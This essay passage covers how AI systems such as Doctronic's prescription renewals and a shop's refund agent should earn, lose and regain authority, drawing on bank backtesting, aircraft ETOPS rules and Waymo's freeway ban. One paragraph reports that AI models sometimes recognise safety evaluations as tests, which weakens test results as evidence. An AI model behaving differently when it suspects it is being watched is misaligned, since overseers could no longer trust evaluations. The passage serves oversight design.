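Suppose a physician's review costs $20 and catches 60% of serious errors (both figures are invented).

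| Loss from a serious error | Rate below which review isn't worth its cost | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |

The evidence required grows in proportion to the stakes. For example, 250 cases are more than enough to let software renew vitamin D prescriptions, but far too few for a blood thinner. A single threshold for every drug would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. A state could instead let software renew the safest drugs without physician review after a few hundred cases, while requiring review for the riskiest drugs for years.

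This standard is demanding because the company must prove its case to 95% confidence while patients bear the consequences of any delay. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If the pilot reduced the problem even slightly, waiting for 90,000 cases could lead to avoidable deaths. However, the state's status report described no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

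### Stopping early

With a fixed gate, reviewers waste information if they wait for the 1,000th case before acting on a bad run. A company may also be tempted to stop as soon as its record looks good. Suppose a system with a true disagreement rate of 2% can pass after 50 cases if it has had no disagreements, and otherwise continues to 250. The option to pass early raises its chance of passing from 44% to 57%.

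Sequential tests avoid both problems by setting rules for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. Suppose a disagreement rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% isn't. The reviewers start with a score of 1 and update it after each case.

1. A disagreement is three times as likely from a 3% system as from a 1% system, so it triples the score.
2. An agreement is slightly less likely from the worse system (97% against 99%), so it multiplies the score by about 0.98.
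3. If the score reaches 19, the system fails. If it falls to 1/19, the system passes. Otherwise the test continues.

These limits keep the chance of failing a 1% system, or passing a 3% one, to about 5%. The system passes after 145 agreements in a row, and each disagreement adds about 54 to the number of agreements it needs. It fails if it has three disagreements in the first 20 cases. On average, the reviewers need about 290 cases to judge a 1% system and 200 to judge a 3% one, while an equally reliable test with a fixed number of cases needs more than 500.

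Stopping early matters most in phase two. A system with a 3% dispute rate would send out an average of about six disputed prescriptions before the test stopped it, compared with about 30 if everyone waited for 1,000 renewals. Early stopping works only if physicians review each renewal promptly.

The test assumes that cases are independent and that the software, the reviewers and the mix of drugs stay the same. Doctronic's customers often return immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 requests may come from far fewer patients. One misunderstood medical history can then produce several errors. Counting patients rather than requests, as the agreement does, is safer.

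### Carrying confidence to higher stakes

A company that has renewed thousands of allergy prescriptions would like those renewals to count as some of the evidence it needs when it moves on to blood pressure drugs. Bayesian methods can include them by starting with an estimate, called a prior, based on earlier evidence and updating it as new cases arrive.

One simple method counts each earlier case as a fraction of a new case. Suppose the software made five errors in 1,000 renewals of allergy drugs, then six in its first 200 renewals of blood pressure drugs.

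| Weight of an allergy case | Combined record | Estimated error rate for blood pressure drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 11 errors in 1,200 | 0.9% |
| One tenth | 6.5 errors in 300 | 2.2% |
| None | 6 errors in 200 | 3.0% |

The estimate depends mostly on the weight, which somebody has to choose. A company eager to expand would choose a high weight, so the state should set it before the new results arrive. More elaborate models estimate the weight by comparing error rates across many groups of drugs. If the rates are similar, each group's estimate gives more weight to results from the other groups. A handful of groups is too few to establish how similar they are.

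Some of the software's skills, such as reading a pill bottle or matching a patient's name, probably carry over from allergy renewals to blood thinner renewals. But an allergy renewal can't test whether the software would notice signs of internal bleeding, because the task doesn't require it to. Allergy cases, however many there are, should therefore count for almost nothing as evidence about rare, severe harm from a blood thinner.

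### Who checks the record

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was running, although the agreement included a promise to share the results with the board. In a letter of April 20 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signers argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

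The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before the launch and that a physician was still approving every refill. It added that phase two would begin only after "consistent safety" in phase one, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to examine the data.

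This is a good answer to the case for immediate suspension. As long as physicians check every renewal properly, the pilot shouldn't be much riskier than ordinary care. But this doesn't address the board's worry about phases two and three, because the state gave no figure for what would count as consistently safe. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, wanted the programme suspended and redesigned to produce usable long-term information.

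The board's description of a refill may also overstate what doctors do. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information used in the pilot with what doctors routinely have when they renew. That comparison is fair, but none of the agreement's benchmarks measures how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so nobody can tell whether a 2% error rate would be an improvement.

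Outsiders have begun to check Doctronic's results. A third-party team that tested the system by attacking it found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's cases. They are more independent than the company's own physicians, but Nonalgorithmic notes that the state was using them in place of an official auditor.

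On October 5, Utah announced a pilot that extends AI prescribing to first prescriptions for acne, which software from Nolla Health will issue with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The treatments are creams and gels (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on an existing one, so Doctronic's record with renewals offers little support for this step. The low stakes offer more support, because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

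The terms have improved in some ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the 12 months of testing when customers can use the software, so the company doesn't lose testing time before the launch. State-approved outside auditors can receive anonymised data for statistical validation. Nolla's terms of service cannot limit its liability for harm, whereas Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms capped damages and required individual arbitration.

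Utah's AI office posted a draft of permanent rules on November 24, while the volunteers were still reviewing the evidence from Doctronic's first phase. The bill, intended for the 2027 session, would divide clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or prescribe for them without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Doctronic's three phases correspond roughly to these classes.

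## Raising, lowering and resetting thresholds

An AI system that has earned more authority can later prove unfit for it, either because its error rate rises or someone discovers a danger that didn't show up in its record. Regulators of banks, aircraft and driverless cars have rules for both increasing and reducing authority.

| | Bank risk models | Twin-engine aircraft | Driverless cars in California |
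|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Calculating the bank's own capital needs | Flying far from an airport | Driving with nobody at the wheel |
| Measure | Days when losses exceed the forecast | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Test miles, a safety case and incidents |
| Trigger for lowering | Five or more such days in 250 | A high rate prompts an investigation; an unsafe condition prompts a restriction | The regulator finds an unreasonable risk or imminent hazard |
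| Consequence | More capital, and eventually loss of the model | A shorter permitted distance, or none | Limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size, or loss of the permit |

### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank must hold capital to absorb losses, and supervisors let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much they need for trading. Holding less capital is cheaper, so a bank can profit from a model that understates its risks.

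Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, a bank's model forecasts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors compare these forecasts with the results of 250 trading days (backtesting) and count the exceptions, the days when the bank lost more than forecast. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A multiplier used to calculate the capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid use of the model.

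A sound model can have five exceptions, enough for a penalty, through bad luck. From the figures in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a sound model has an 89.2% chance of four or fewer exceptions, which leaves a 10.8% chance of a penalty. The table repeats the calculation for worse models.

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
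| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Legion's first gate in Utah also allows four failures in 250, so a system with a 2% disagreement rate has the same 44% chance of passing. The Basel Committee rejected a single cut-off because none gives a low chance of both passing an inaccurate model and failing an accurate one. In the amber zone, the bank keeps its model but must hold more capital, and can give the supervisor further evidence. An AI agent's operator could similarly lower the agent's limit and audit more of its decisions before judging whether anything is wrong.

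The Committee set the amber penalties to roughly correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, twice the expected 1%. If losses follow a bell curve, raising the forecasts by about 13% would restore the 1% rate, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. By the same logic, if the refund agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the shop should halve its stakes threshold from $500 to $250 rather than switch the agent off.

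A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing the records of a bad day. Supervisors also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to a standard formula, while the others keep their models.

Backtesting has had mixed results. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks, where accurate models would have produced about 74. Those banks were overstating their risks, perhaps partly because exceptions are embarrassing and costly. In the 2008 financial crisis, several large international banks had far more than ten exceptions because their models relied on data from calmer markets. The count also leaves out the size of each miss, so a loss $1 over the forecast counts the same as one $1 billion over.

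### Flying further from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the crew must reach an airport on the remaining engine. US rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave special permission. The FAA first allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean in 1977, then up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

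The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the engine shutdown rates in the next table. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the shutdown rate by the diversion length (330 minutes for the bottom row) and assumes that the two engines fail independently.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Highest rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in | Chance that the second engine fails on the way |
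|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 18,000 |

For approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, a manufacturer whose engine shutdown rate is above 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours must also list fixes that would bring it down to that level. The usual route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world's fleet, enough for about five shutdowns at that rate. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, an airline normally also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that level before flying up to 180. AI agents also need evidence both from other deployments and from the shop using them, because a vendor's good results elsewhere don't show that the shop has connected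 the agent to the right accounts.

Worldwide, these flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the rate the FAA had once thought achievable. The FAA credits much of this improvement to its design and maintenance requirements. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but the prospect of shorter routes gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to fix the cause of each shutdown.

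A high engine-shutdown rate is a poor reason to withdraw authority from a small airline. In the FAA's example, ten aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps the airline above the 0.01 limit for 12 months. Even if the airline's true rate were exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years. The FAA therefore won't revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. Under federal regulations, a rate above 0.02 for the longest flights obliges the airline to review its operations and report within 30 days. This small airline would need two shutdowns in a year to exceed that rate, which would happen in about 17% of years if its true rate were 0.01.

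The FAA acts much faster when it finds a specific danger. In April 2018, it cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported. After one engine failed, crews would run the other at high thrust, and the resulting vibration could break its blades. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect on publication, without prior public comment, and gave operators three days to revise their flight manuals. The FAA had known about blade failures for a year, but it couldn't have learned from a count of shutdowns that one failure made the next more likely.

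### From city streets to freeways

California has separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and fully deploying them. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes these permits as ascending steps. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

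By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash show only that such crashes happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so. The safety case therefore matters much more than the mileage. The Department of Motor Vehicles must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the regulations don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

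Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a far longer record. According to its own published analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes over more than 100 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That is a lot of evidence about injuries but little about deaths, since human drivers in the United States cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles. The California DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

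On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

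The DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit instead of withdrawing it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and city service continued. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The DMV was right to restrict Waymo's driving on freeways, where the problem had recurred, and a car can easily detect whether it is on one. Waymo pointed out that its cars on Highway 101 had hit nobody, but a regulator shouldn't wait until a road worker is injured to act. A stronger objection is that people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway now ride with human drivers, who may crash more often. Waymo's overall record can't settle this, because it doesn't show how its cars perform around freeway construction.

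### Rules an operator can write in advance

Suppose the shop audits 300 random refund decisions a month. An agent with a 2% error rate will average six errors per audit. Before launch, the shop writes a rule that if an audit finds 12 or more errors, the agent's refund limit falls from $2,000 to $1,000 the same day. The limit returns to $2,000 only after three consecutive audits with fewer than 12 errors.

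An agent whose error rate is still 2% has about a 2% chance of triggering the rule in any month. If its error rate has doubled to 4%, the chance is 54% in any month and 79% within two months. Getting the limit back requires passing three audits in a row, which the 2% agent does about 94% of the time and the 4% agent only about 10%.

Lowering authority faster than raising it makes sense because the shop pays for extra reviews if it lowers the limit unnecessarily, but wrong refunds keep going out if it leaves the limit too high. But a good agent has about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and each leads to at least three months of extra reviews. For decisions with small stakes, restoring authority sooner may be cheaper.

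Fixing the trigger in advance prevents arguments after a bad month, when a manager might blame the Christmas rush. But no list of triggers covers everything. The problem with the 787's engines, for example, emerged from an engineering finding rather than a rate. So someone at the shop should also be able to lower a limit immediately if they find a dangerous problem, even if the audits look fine.

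The shop should keep separate limits for separate tasks, so that mistakes about refunds don't automatically stop supplier payments. It should lower both limits only if the cause of the mistakes affects both tasks, such as an agent that misreads decimal points.

Permissions can also expire. After the 2018 restriction, Europe's aviation regulator let engines with new or refurbished blades continue unrestricted long flights until they reached 300 flight cycles, according to the FAA's *CAN 2018-05* (2018). A cycle is roughly one flight, so the permission expired with wear rather than on a set date. The shop could let the agent's higher limit lapse after six months or 20,000 decisions. Expiry helps only if renewal requires a fresh audit, since otherwise people will renew out of habit.

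Whoever moves the limit shouldn't profit from raising it. That rules out a vendor who charges for each automated decision and a manager whose bonus depends on cutting staff. Governments can have the same conflict, as British Columbia did when it expanded its online tribunal's jurisdiction partly to save its public car insurer money. But an auditor who takes the blame for every error and gets no credit for faster refunds will keep limits too low, so the shop should give the auditor figures on delays and review costs as well as errors.

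### Software that withdraws permission

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds several of these choices into software. The design works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's owner sets a ceiling on what it may ever do.
2. The software checks whether each piece of evidence about the agent is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions.
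3. It uses the remaining evidence and the owner's policy to work out what the agent may do now, which can be anything up to the ceiling.
4. Whenever that authority changes, a version number goes up. Before an action takes effect, the software rejects any approval that carries an old number.

Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner tested under certain market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the test results may still be valid for those conditions but no longer apply to the current ones. The software can then limit the agent to smaller trades, require human approval or let the agent only make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent can regain authority if better evidence arrives.

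The version number prevents a payment from going out on an approval made under an old limit. Suppose the shop's software approves a $1,500 refund at 9:00, the limit falls to $1,000 at 9:05, and the payment is due to leave at 9:10. An ordinary queue would send the money, but under Shajari's design the 9:00 approval is no longer valid and the refund needs a new one.

Shajari tested the design in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can apply its rules in one field, but not that the rules prevent harm. An owner still has to decide how much evidence justifies how much authority, and if the owner chooses poorly, the software would enforce the wrong limits.

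### What makes old evidence stale

A new model version is the clearest reason to doubt an old record. If last spring's model handled ten thousand refunds, that record is direct evidence about that model only. Its successor may be better on average and still misapply a policy that the old one applied correctly. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory can have similar effects. Some agents revise their own instructions and memory as they work, so there may be no release date to prompt a new test. In Shajari's design, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after such a change.

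The people using the system can change too. If the shop starts selling abroad, the agent will have to handle unfamiliar receipts, languages and consumer laws. An audit drawn mostly from the old customers would reveal little about the new ones, so the shop should sample them separately.

Fraudsters adapt to the threshold. Once they learn that the agent pays claims of up to $2,000 on its own, they will submit claims for $1,900. The rule of three holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and someone looking for a weakness will send cases that don't. Even a very long clean record from before an attack is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle it.

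A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. During safety evaluations, AI models sometimes remark that they are probably being tested. Such a remark doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, but good conduct in a test is weaker evidence about real work if the model can tell the two apart. Random audits of real decisions largely avoid this problem because the model acts before anyone selects the case.

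### Retesting when models change every few months

The simplest response to a new model is to withdraw the agent's authority and test it again from the beginning. At the earlier figure of $18 per blind decision, testing 1,200 refunds would cost $21,600. Each decision the agent makes alone saves a $6 review, so it must make 3,600 decisions alone to recover the cost of the test. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month and changes models every three months would handle only 3,000 refunds per model, so it would never recover the cost.

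Showing that software is safe enough for high-stakes decisions takes time as well as money. At its pace so far, Doctronic would need decades to show that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000, even without resetting the count. If every new model reset the count to zero, a company working at that pace would never finish. Its software shouldn't gain authority over such decisions on its track record alone, however good each model seems. A person should keep checking the decisions unless a hard limit can prevent the serious harm.

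Full retesting also discourages improvement. California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change to a driverless car's operation, and the modification brings new mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements. Covington warns that manufacturers may need to plan for the resulting delay. To avoid the delay and extra work, an operator might keep an old model that makes more mistakes than its replacement.

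Aviation rules allow a partial reset. When Boeing introduced the 777, the FAA created a way to approve long flights before an aircraft had any service record. The manufacturer had to show that the new design avoided known flaws in earlier aircraft, pass demanding tests, and then track problems in service. If it later changes the aircraft, it may be able to track less. Under the rule published by CustomsMobile, if a change requires a new engine certificate, the FAA may let the manufacturer track every problem with the new engine installation but only problems with changed systems in the rest of the aircraft.

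This works less well for AI agents. Engineers can often tell which parts of an aircraft a new engine affects, but a new language model can change every decision the agent makes. The shop could treat a new payment tool as a changed part, but it should treat a new model as a change to the whole agent.

Replaying old cases makes testing a new model much cheaper. Suppose the shop runs 5,000 past refund claims through the new model without issuing any refunds, and its decisions differ from the old model's on 150. Having a person decide those 150 blind would cost $2,700. This would show which model does better on those claims, but it would miss mistakes that both models make. Old claims also contain no new kinds of fraud, so the shop should start the new model at a lower limit and audit its first real decisions.

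The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software agree on such steps in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. In its guidance for AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the software passes the tests. For example, the maker of software that detects tumours in chest scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and release the update only if it misses no more tumours than before.

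The shop could approve a similar plan for its refund agent. A new model from the same supplier can take over if it makes no more errors than the old one on replayed claims. Its limit is $1,000 until it passes three monthly audits, and the old model stays available in case it fails. New tasks, new tools and any limit above $2,000 need a separate decision.

Plans of this kind work best for small, predictable changes. The FDA expects them to describe specific modifications the manufacturer can test, but a new general-purpose model may differ from the old one in ways nobody thought to list. It could pass every refund test and still be easier for a fraudster to trick into changing a supplier's bank details. The shop's plan should therefore include attempts to deceive the new model, and a person should still have to approve every change of bank account, however well the model does in testing.
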